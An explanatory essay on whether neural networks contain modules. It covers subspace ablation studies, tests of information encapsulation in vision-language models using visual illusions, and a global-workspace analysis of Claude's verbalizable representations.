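- A *bounded linear* map may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit. It must be invertible, so that no information is lost.

The two-unit layer, with activations 5 and 10, shows what the last version adds. Suppose function A uses only the first unit, and function B uses the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8, whose reading is 11. The two directions aren't at right angles, so ablating A by setting the first unit to zero also lowers B's reading to 8, which appears to damage B too. A linear map can avoid this by changing the activations to 0 and 13.75, which sets A's reading to zero and keeps B's at 11.

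So besides removing something, the linear version raised the second unit from 10 to 13.75 to make up for what B would otherwise have lost. This adjustment seems legitimate if the question is whether the two readings can vary independently, but it is less like damage to a brain than the word "ablation" suggests. Saha and colleagues keep such adjustments under control by limiting the map's *condition number*, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. This ratio is 1 for any rotation and 2 for the map in the example.

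The three versions are nested, because every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is linear. So in principle, a looser version can never do worse than a stricter one.

### The objective and the index

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that each block is sufficient for its own task. A simple linear readout tries to produce the correct answers to task A from the first block alone, and another does the same for task B from the second. Training adjusts Q and the readouts to minimise

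error on A from block A + error on B from block B + λ × a penalty

where the penalty keeps Q within the permitted kind of map and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective doesn't require block A to be useless for task B. The researchers find out whether it is by ablating each block and running the network on new trials.

They summarise the effects of the two ablations in a double dissociation index. Let S₁ and S₂ be the drops in accuracy that each ablation is supposed to cause, one for each task, and let C₁ and C₂ be the drops it causes in the other task. Then

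DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects. Negative results count as zero. The index is fairly strict because one strong effect can't make up for a weak one.

Saha and colleagues tested ten networks that received noisy evidence about both motion and colour. A context signal determined which of the two the network had to report. The undamaged networks were 87.2% accurate on each. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the side effects are 0.036 for colour and 0.026 for motion. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278, close to the average of 0.277 that they report for linear maps with 15-dimensional subspaces.

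An index of 0.278 indicates a strong dissociation, even though the scale runs to 1. Each answer was a choice between two directions, so a network that guessed would be right half the time, and the index could hardly exceed 0.37 unless an ablation made the network systematically wrong. The dissociation appeared only with linear maps, as permutations and rotations gave values near zero.

### Networks trained on 11 tasks

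In their main test, Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 tasks at once. The tasks come from a 2019 study by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues on how one network organises many abilities. In the Anti task, a stimulus appears in one direction and the network must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, two stimuli appear and the network must report which is stronger. The two tasks seem to have no computation in common.

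Yang's team had measured how much each unit's activity varied across the trials of each task. If V(A) and V(B) are a unit's variances on tasks A and B, its score is

(V(A) − V(B)) / (V(A) + V(B))

A score of 1 means the unit varies only during task A, and −1 means it varies only during task B. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, so its variance during one task had to be more than three times its variance during the other.

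The outcome depended on the fixed function that each unit applies to its total. The softplus function turns negative totals into values near zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. With softplus, 74% of the units were specialised for either Anti or DM1. The tanh function squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1, and with tanh only 30% of the units were specialised. Yang's team had found the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure. In 2024, Laura Driscoll and colleagues suggested that such networks might have functional structure that doesn't correspond to single units.

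The double dissociation index for Anti and DM1 supports that suggestion:

| Function | Units | After a rotation | After a bounded linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The scores for units come from ranking the units by variance and ablating the most specialised. Searching for a better selection of units in the tanh network raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation raised it to 0.37, so the functions were partly separable even though no set of units separated them well.

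If ablation reduced a network to random responses on one task and didn't affect the other, the index would be between about 0.75 and 0.8. The undamaged networks were right more than 95% of the time. A response counts as correct if it falls within π/5 radians (36 degrees) of the target, so a random direction would be right one time in five. The softplus network's index is close to the 0.75 to 0.8 range, and the tanh network's is a little over half as high.

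For softplus units, the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73, although every rotation is also a permitted linear map. So the linear search missed a better solution that was available to it. This can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best map, and because Saha and colleagues chose between candidate maps using a rough stand-in for the index. The difference is small, but it means that a low score doesn't rule out a good division. The 0.00 for tanh units is more reliable than most, since two methods of choosing units gave poor results.

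Anti and DM1 are only one of the 55 pairs of tasks. Saha and colleagues tested two more, each pairing DM1 with a task that builds on it. One of these tasks adds a delay between the two stimuli, so the network has to remember the first. The other adds irrelevant stimuli that the network must ignore. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

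That is what you would expect if the network uses the same machinery to compare two stimuli in each task. It contrasts with the network that learned to add twice, but that network's two sums had separate inputs and outputs, while these tasks mostly share theirs. It also limits the main result, since the tanh network's separable subspaces for two tasks with nothing in common are weak evidence that its 11 abilities form a set of modules.

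### Images and sentences

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues use a different objective, because the models have no pair of tasks with simple right answers. They train Q on examples that share one property and differ in another. In vision, the properties are content (what the picture shows and how it is arranged) and style (its texture, colours and artistic manner). The same street scene painted in two styles should have similar vectors in the content block, and two different scenes in one style should have similar vectors in the style block. For each example x with a matching partner x⁺, the loss for a block is

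−log [exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x⁻)/τ)]

Here sim is the similarity of two examples within the block, the sum runs over non-matching examples x⁻, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. Training lowers the loss by bringing matching examples together and pushing non-matching ones apart.

The researchers combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles to make 640,000 training images. They tested on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so each test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a transformer for images, neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. This ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and only 1.1 with a permutation. The corresponding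 ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02.

Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family, an older design in which even the linear map hardly separated the two properties. Saha and colleagues suggest that these models may encode style in a form that a linear map can't easily isolate.

The researchers tried to separate a sentence's meaning from its grammatical structure in language models. They trained the maps on 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, along with new sentences that had the same structure but different words. To test the maps, they had another language model write 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences of matching structure for each of 627 sentences. They then checked whether they could use the meaning subspace to find the paraphrases and the structure subspace to find the sentences with matching structure.

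For syntax, the score is (a − b)/a, where a is the syntactic subspace's success rate at finding a sentence with the same structure and b is the semantic subspace's success rate at the same task. A score of 1 means the semantic subspace never succeeds. The score for semantics reverses the roles of syntax and semantics. With one guess allowed, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for semantics using a linear map. A rotation gave 0.85 and 0.48, and a permutation gave zero for both.

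The subspaces may have picked up something simpler than syntax and semantics. Paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so the semantic subspace might partly match vocabulary. They find the syntactic result more striking because sentences with the same structure have few words in common. However, their printed examples all describe animals or people and contain "through", "in their" or "on their", and "when", in that order. A subspace could match many such sentences from these few words and their positions.

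Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content separates from style, and syntax from semantics, "under subspace ablation". But according to their methods, these results are based on retrieval.

In their own motion and colour experiment, they looked for the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in its signal, yet ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks carried the information along these directions without depending on either one to make their decisions. The retrieval results don't rule out the same possibility for style in a vision model.

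Comparisons with brain imaging provide some independent support for the vision and language subspaces. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to features such as texture, while the content subspace better predicted activity in areas that recognise objects. The semantic subspace predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the syntactic one, but the undivided representation did best. These results suggest that the division corresponds to something beyond the researchers' labels, but they don't show that the models use the two subspaces for different jobs.

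### Finding a division or imposing one

A linear map with thousands of adjustable numbers might be flexible enough to divide any network into any two parts, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this.

Each map learned in the motion and colour networks was compared with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. New maps trained after the correct answers were shuffled had an index of 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels reduced both ratios to about 1, which means no separation.

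As another control, the researchers tried to separate two properties that can't be independent, the exact content of a digit image and the category of digit it belongs to. Anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the category, so finding two modules would have shown the method to be unreliable. The method found none, although it separated content from style in the same images. It also failed to separate the overlapping pairs among the 11 tasks, which serve as a similar check.

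These controls are good evidence that the method doesn't create divisions out of nothing. But shuffled labels are an easy test, because they correspond to nothing in the network. A harder test would involve two properties that a network represents but never uses. For example, a vision model's activations might record the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture. A linear map could probably separate the two, and retrieval would then suggest a module for each, even if neither affected what the model did.

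The map seems to find a division that exists in the network, but the researchers choose which division to look for. A country's voters can similarly be divided by age or by income, and both divisions are real, but the political parties need not be organised around either. Ablation provides some evidence that a division is part of how a network works, because it shows that the network's behaviour depends on the subspaces. This evidence is therefore much stronger for the recurrent networks than for the vision and language models.

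Even in the recurrent networks, each function apparently depends on something outside its own subspace as well as on the subspace itself. When the researchers ablated the residual in the motion and colour networks, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 72% on both tasks. They conclude that the residual holds or supports information that is shared or redundant.

This doesn't show that either function violates encapsulation, because the residual might carry only the evidence that both functions take as input. But neither this experiment nor any of the other searches, from weight masks to language units, shows that a part is encapsulated. Like the invented dog-and-wolf classifier, a part could pass all these tests while using information from other parts. The fixed-input test would be easy to run on the motion and colour networks by holding the motion evidence constant, varying the colour evidence,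 and checking whether the activity in the motion subspace changed.

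## Testing encapsulation with visual illusions

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text. You can run a fixed-input test on one by showing it the Müller-Lyer figure, telling it that the two lines are equal, and asking which line looks longer. A model that still picks a line behaves like a person who has measured the lines and still sees them as unequal.

But similar behaviour doesn't show that the model's visual processing is encapsulated, because the model's answer comes from the whole network, including parts with access to both the image and the text. Whether text can reach the visual processing depends on how engineers connected the parts of the network, which you can often check in the design.

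### Encapsulation by wiring

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design for models that take both images and text. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a series of vectors called visual tokens. A small connecting layer converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, and the language model receives them ahead of the text. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Visual Representations* that in most such models, text can't influence how the image is encoded and can only work on the encoder's fixed outputs.

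An encoder of this kind passes the fixed-input test automatically, because the same image gives the same output whatever the user has written. It also handles only images and processes every image it receives. These properties make it more like a Fodor module than any part researchers have found by ablation, though its encapsulation was designed rather than discovered. Language may still have shaped the encoder during training. CLIP, for example, is an encoder that learned from images paired with text. Encapsulation permits this slow, diachronic influence.

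The insulation of image processing from text can extend into the language model. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it. The image usually comes first, so later text can't change anything the network computes at the image's positions.

Text can change a model's visual representations if it comes before the image. Liu's team tested how well one model's visual representations picked out objects in photographs of motorways at night. The score rose from 63.4 to 68.2 when a correct description of the setting preceded the image, and fell to 62.1 when the description was wrong. Whether a sentence can affect the visual representations therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the image.

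In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied how text affects a model's processing of an image when the text comes first. They asked questions such as how many shapes were red, and trained a simple classifier to tell from an object's visual tokens whether the question concerned that object. The classifier did no better than chance in the early layers but succeeded in the middle and late ones. When the text only described the objects, the classifier stayed at chance in every layer. They could also change the model's answers by adding the direction for "relevant" to the wrong object's tokens. For example, a model asked to count green shapes included a blue cross.

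This shows that text reaches the visual tokens, but it may not violate encapsulation. A question about red shapes doesn't specify which shapes are red. It seems closer to directing attention, which on Quilty-Dunn's view leaves encapsulation intact. The wrong descriptions in the motorway experiment are a better example of outside information influencing visual processing, although their effect was small.

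Engineers can also let text into the encoder itself. Ruthardt's team did this by adding layers that update each visual vector as follows:

new vector = old vector + tanh(α) × contribution from the text

At the start of training α is zero, so the text has no effect and the encoder works as it did before. As training moves α away from zero, the text begins to influence the encoder. The researchers tested the modified encoder on finding images that contained the same small object, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. The original encoder found a correct match 43.7% of the time, and the modified one, given the object's name, 96.0%. Naming the wrong object cut the score by 48.3 percentage points. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) lists several other designs in which the text influences visual features, so we can't assume without checking that a vision-language model's encoder is encapsulated.

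### Eight ways of asking about an illusion

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) reports the most thorough test of how whole models answer. Famous illusions appear in training data together with their explanations, so a model might recognise the Müller-Lyer figure and repeat what people say about it. To make this less likely, Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, including illusions of length, brightness, colour and motion, and varied the images' colours, sizes and positions.

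Each illusion has three versions. The normal version contains the features that cause the illusion, such as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure. For illusions in which the viewer compares two things, the reversed version swaps these features, so that in the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the other line should look longer. The control version removes or neutralises the features. Some controls also contain a real difference of 10%, to check that the models can detect one.

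Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For two equal lines, one above the other, where the illusion makes the top one look longer, the levels are:

- a false statement that the bottom line is slightly longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
- the question of which line looks longer, with nothing added
- the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
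- the question of which line is *actually* longer
- the question about looks, with the information that the figure is an illusion
- the same, with the kind of illusion
- the same, with its name
- the true statement that the lines are the same length, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"

He tested two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering) off and on. With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, he collected 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking mode, or 460,800 in total.

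The share of answers that match the illusion would be a poor measure by itself. "Even so" hints that the lines look different, and a model might simply prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose between, Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure:

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

D is the fraction of answers that name the illusion side, counted across the normal and reversed images and excluding answers of "same". A model that always answers "top" names the illusion side in only one of the two versions, so its D is 0.5. A model that always follows the arrowheads has a D of 1. If a model gave 100 answers, of which 40 were "same", 51 named the illusion side and 9 named the other side, D would be 51/60 = 0.85.

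The other 12 illusions use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the viewer sees a triangle. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from their share on the illusion images. He counted an illusion as driven by the stimulus if D was reliably above 0.5 or this difference was reliably above zero.

### Answers before and after the truth

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after the truth | Average D after the truth | Illusions driven by the stimulus after the truth |
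|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The models usually gave the illusion answer when asked which line looked longer, even after reading that the lines were equal, but almost never when asked which line was actually longer. For Sonnet with thinking, D was 0.81 with the neutral question and 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) after it was told the truth. Telling the models the kind of illusion or its name didn't reduce illusion answers either. Warning them not to be fooled did, perhaps because the warning sounds like a request for the physical fact.

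The averages hide large differences between illusions. On the Müller-Lyer figure, whenever Sonnet named a side after being told the truth, it named the side that looks longer to people. On the Ponzo figure, where converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, its D was about 0.5. That may be because the drawing doesn't produce a strong illusion, since Watanabe didn't test it on people. When Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested people for *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, only 28.9% thought the lines in the team's own Ponzo figure looked different.

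The results for Haiku without thinking show that simpler measures can be misleading. The model gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its D was 0.55, so its choice of side had little to do with the arrowheads or other inducing features.

The false statement always favoured the side opposite the illusion, yet D on the illusion images was between 0.81 and 0.87. This means little for Haiku without thinking. On control images, where the false statement named a side at random, 69% of Haiku's side answers went to the side that wasn't named, apparently because it treated "even so" as signalling a contrast. The same tendency would lead it to choose the illusion side on the illusion images.

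Sonnet tended to do the opposite. When it picked a side on control images, it picked the side named in the false statement 84% of the time. Its answers on the illusion images therefore went against a statement it would otherwise tend to follow, which is better evidence that something in the image caused them.

But Sonnet's behaviour on the control images also counts against encapsulation of the system as a whole. Two plain equal lines still look equal to a person who is told that one is longer, whereas Sonnet's reports of how such lines looked depended on the text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes work by Ailin Deng and colleagues in which other models also followed false text descriptions, even when the images plainly contradicted them. The effect depended on the text's relevance, whether it came before or after the image, and the model's size.

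### Answers from the shape of a figure

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even when Watanabe had removed the illusion. One is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that nobody drew. In the control version the notches face outwards and people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90–100% of calls. They also called the Fraser figure a spiral when its circles lacked the twisted pattern that makes them look like one. They reported movement or shimmering in control versions of the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two still images that normally seem to move.

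The two models differed on the fifth figure, the rotating snakes. Both answered that the control version rotated. But when Sonnet with thinking had to name the direction of rotation in the illusion images, it almost always chose the direction that people see (D = 0.99 on the neutral question). Haiku gave the same direction for every image, so its answers seem to have relied only on the information that the figure is supposed to rotate.

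In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' thinking before they replied included the illusion's name and its "typical" answer. At least some of the illusion answers therefore probably came from memory.

### Illusions where there are none

Researchers had suspected for some time that models were answering from memory. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed eight models images that resembled famous illusions but weren't illusions. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really was much longer. The three leading models at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of these images as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also described some plain control images as illusions, such as two blocks that really differed in brightness.

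Shinozaki's team asked GPT-4o and people separately how things in an image appeared and how they actually were. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of images, compared with 62.5% for people. The team then altered the illusions GPT-4o had got right so that the apparent difference was real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14.3% of these images, while people did so for all of them. In 81% of cases, GPT-4o was right about how things appeared (for example, that one circle looked bigger) but wrong about how they actually were.

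In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind, VI-Probe, on 15 models with 27 illusions. They altered each illusion so that the correct answer changed, and did the same to control images that lacked the features that cause the illusion. A model was counted as correct only if it gave the right answer to both a question such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and its opposite.

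OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, so some of the altered images were simply hard for it. The researchers divided the drop on the illusions by the drop on the controls:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

Sun's team interprets an R well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the image. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an R of about 1.01, which the team describes as competition between perception and memory. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better on the altered illusions (50.66%) than on the originals (45.52%), so it seems to have relied less on memory.

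VI-Probe exposes a gap in Watanabe's experiment. The models he tested almost always said that the lines in an illusion were equal. Their answers could reflect accurate vision, but he included real differences only in the control images, so a model could also have recognised the illusion and given the textbook answer. GPT-5 seems to have done something like that. The Claude models Watanabe tested are newer and might do better, but we can't tell from his data.

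The VI-Probe team also told models to set aside what they knew and judge only by what was visible. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on the altered images rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its score on the originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction switched the model from memory to visual analysis. However, a model that only changed its standard reply from "equal" to "unequal" would show a similar pattern. GPT-5 didn't do this for every image, since it still got all the equal control images right. Among equal shapes, it now misjudged mainly those shown with the illusion's inducing features, which is also what you would expect if those features distorted its vision.

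### Distorted vision or learned descriptions

There are two main explanations for a model still giving the illusory answer after being told the truth. One is that the arrowheads distort its internal estimate of length and the text can't correct it, which would be close to Fodor's account of human vision. The other is that the model has learned how people describe such figures. It detects which way the arrowheads point and answers that the line with outward-pointing tails looks longer, much as a colour-blind student might learn from a textbook which colours clash.

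Watanabe says his data can't distinguish the two explanations. The new drawings and reversed versions make it unlikely that the models memorized particular images, but a learned description applies just as well to a new drawing. If the arrowheads are reversed, the description applies to the other line, so relying on it would also give a D of 1.

Distortion is a plausible explanation because simpler networks show it without any descriptions to learn from. In 2018, Watanabe and colleagues reported that networks trained for prediction reproduced illusory motion. Learned descriptions are also a plausible explanation, since *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that models trained only on text acquire extensive knowledge of the visual world.

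The learned-description account seems to need fewer assumptions. It easily explains why the answer depends so much on whether the question contains "looks" or "actually", and it fits the cases where the models answered from the figure's shape. If vision is distorted, the models also need another source for the fact that the lines are equal before anyone tells them. That source could be memory, however, and different illusions may have different explanations.

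### An experiment inside the network

To decide between them, researchers would have to measure the network's internal estimate of length. They could use an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two that Song and colleagues studied. That team looked at shape and colour but not at size or brightness, which many illusions involve.

The researchers would first train a linear readout to estimate the difference in length between two lines from the visual tokens. Both lines in each training image should have the same arrowheads, so that the arrowheads favour neither line. A readout trained only on plain lines might mistake arrowheads for extra length. The researchers would then apply the readout to the visual tokens for a Müller-Lyer figure with equal lines. If the readout gave a difference of, say, 6% in the direction of the illusion, the visual tokens would contain a distorted estimate. If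 it gave zero and the model's answer was still that one line looked longer, the answer would probably come from a learned description.

The next step is a fixed-input test on the readout. The sentence "The two lines are the same length" is placed before the image, where it can influence the visual tokens. If the readout's estimate moves towards zero, the visual processing in the language model isn't encapsulated. Placing the same sentence after the image serves as a control, because it can't influence the visual tokens from there. An irrelevant sentence before the image would show whether any text has the same effect.

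The researchers would also have to check that the model uses the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that on 33.3% of questions about artistic style, a model answered wrongly even though its visual representations pointed to the right answer. So they should shift the visual tokens along the length direction until the readout gives zero, and ask the model again which line looks longer. The same shift should change the model's answers about lines that really differ, and a random shift of equal size should have little effect.

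| Explanation | Estimate for equal lines | Estimate after the truth | Answer after researchers correct the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated distortion | Unequal | Still unequal | "Same" |
| Distortion that text can correct | Unequal | Closer to equal | "Same" |
| Learned description | Equal | Equal | Names the illusion side, since there is nothing to correct |

If the estimate is unequal but the model still names the illusion side after the correction, the visual tokens contain a distortion that the answer doesn't depend on.

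The length direction should come from images, not from words such as "longer". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted concepts derived from text at a model's image positions, the model never reported seeing or thinking of them, at any layer or strength. Directions derived from images and from text became more alike deeper in the network. The closest text direction to an image direction belonged to the same concept for 4% of concepts at layer 13 and 67% at layer 53. An intervention that uses a direction derived from text could therefore fail even if the model's answer depends on a distorted estimate of length.

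## Reportable and routine processing in language models

The experiments with illusions test information encapsulation but not limited central access, which keeps a module's intermediate steps hidden from the rest of the mind. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of language models that is relevant to both. They report that a model can talk about and reason with a small part of its activity, while much of its routine work does not use that part. They took the idea from a theory of consciousness that assumes the brain has modules.

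### Global workspace theory

According to *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. They share a limited-capacity store called the workspace. When information enters the workspace, the brain broadcasts it to the other processors. Suppose you are chatting in the kitchen and smell burning. Once the smell reaches the workspace, you can mention it, remember the pan on the stove and get up to turn off the gas, although speech, memory and movement depend on different processors.

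Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory for the brain with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe two signs that information has entered the workspace. One is *ignition*, in which brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. The other is a bottleneck, which explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

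The theory is most directly about *access consciousness*, a term the philosopher Ned Block used in 1995. Information is access conscious if a person can use it freely to reason, speak and control their actions. Block contrasted this with *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience feels like. Researchers disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness is anything more than access consciousness.

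### Whether the processors must be encapsulated

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that vision, language and motor control each rest on "fast, parallel, and encapsulated cerebral circuits". They think conscious access evolved to break this modularity so that these circuits could share information.

This resembles Fodor's view, but the broadcast is hard to reconcile with strict encapsulation. If every processor can read the workspace while it works, outside information can influence every processor. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, someone who has just measured the lines is conscious that they are equal, so according to the theory her brain broadcasts this fact. The lines still look unequal to her, so her visual system either doesn't receive the fact or can't use it. A defender could say that a processor takes in broadcast information only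 when it starts a job, or only if the information is in a form it can use. Either answer keeps some encapsulation, but it also means that broadcast information is not always available to every processor.

Other writers set weaker requirements for the processors. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues write in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the theory requires specialised subsystems that work in parallel and can each do sophisticated work internally. Their conditions don't mention encapsulation, and they suspect that the traditional picture of the brain's modules is idealised. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also uses "module" loosely. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that, if the theory is true, it might be easy to make *language agents* conscious. These are programs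 that combine a language model with components such as a memory and a planner. The components have separate jobs, but a planner that searches the memory while it plans isn't a Fodor module.

The weaker reading seems sufficient for most of what the theory explains. A workspace is useful only if the processors don't already share everything, since otherwise a broadcast would add no new information. There must therefore be some limit on what they share by default, but each processor can still use outside information.

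### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a search for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each of a system's inputs on each of its outputs. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and the output is the residual stream at the final layer, at that position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

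J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The model has a fixed table, W, that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To read an earlier layer, the researchers multiply h by J, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply W. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the layer's activity tends to make the model output, now or later.

The lens averages over prompts because a direction may promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. Suppose that moving h one unit along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 5 in one prompt, but lowers it by 2 in a second and by 3 in a third. The average is zero, so the lens gives that direction no weight. A direction that raises the score by 2 in all three prompts has an average of 2. Averaging in this way gives each token its own direction at each layer.

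There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as everything one can build by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. So the J-space isn't a subspace in the ordinary sense, and it shares its units with everything else the model represents. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The lens finds little meaningful content in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly finds the next token.

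The J-space typically has about 25 active token directions, but many of them can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, the J-space soon contained nearly the whole list of 80, including animals that the model hadn't read yet. This suggests that the model was representing the category rather than remembering the individual words.

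### Replacing one silent thought with another

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out that the animal is a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

This kind of replacement exchanges the amounts of the two token directions in the activation. If the activation contains 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", the exchange subtracts 0.8 of the "spider" direction and adds 0.8 of the "ant" direction. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions does not change. In a test on 50 two-step questions, replacing the unspoken middle step led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fit the new step in 70% of trials, compared with 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

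One replacement can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. The method was less reliable in the larger test, which also used months, animals and number words. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Results were best for countries and among the worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

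### Spanish and French

The most important experiment for the question of modules used eight short passages. Each was written in a language that was obvious from the text but that the passage never named. The researchers gave the model four kinds of task, and each time they exchanged the true language for another in the J-space while the model processed the question. With a Spanish passage and an exchange of "Spanish" for "French", the results were:

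| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

In other tasks of the second kind, the model's word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the exchange in almost every trial, while performance on the other two hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four kinds of task, so its presence there doesn't mean the model is using it.

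This clearly separates two uses of the same fact. But the researchers made the exchange only at the positions of the question. The Spanish passage was still there, and attention could carry information from it to wherever the model was writing. The model may have continued in Spanish because it could still read Spanish, much as you could continue a Spanish sentence in front of you even if someone had persuaded you that the language was called French.

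### Counting characters

When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains to break it in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues compared three tasks using 11 passages of this kind.

When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked how long the lines of one passage were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more positions, although it never had to write a number.

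The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, this time at every position. The model gave the length as 65 and the first letter as "S", but it still broke lines in the same place.

The last result is less surprising than it looks, because exchanging numbers that are barely present in the J-space changes very little. It shows that the model can break lines without a count in the J-space, but not that a count would have no effect on line-breaking if one were there. The Spanish experiment is a better test of this, because the name of the language was present in the J-space during the routine tasks too.

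### Removing the J-space

To see what else depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any tokens among the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

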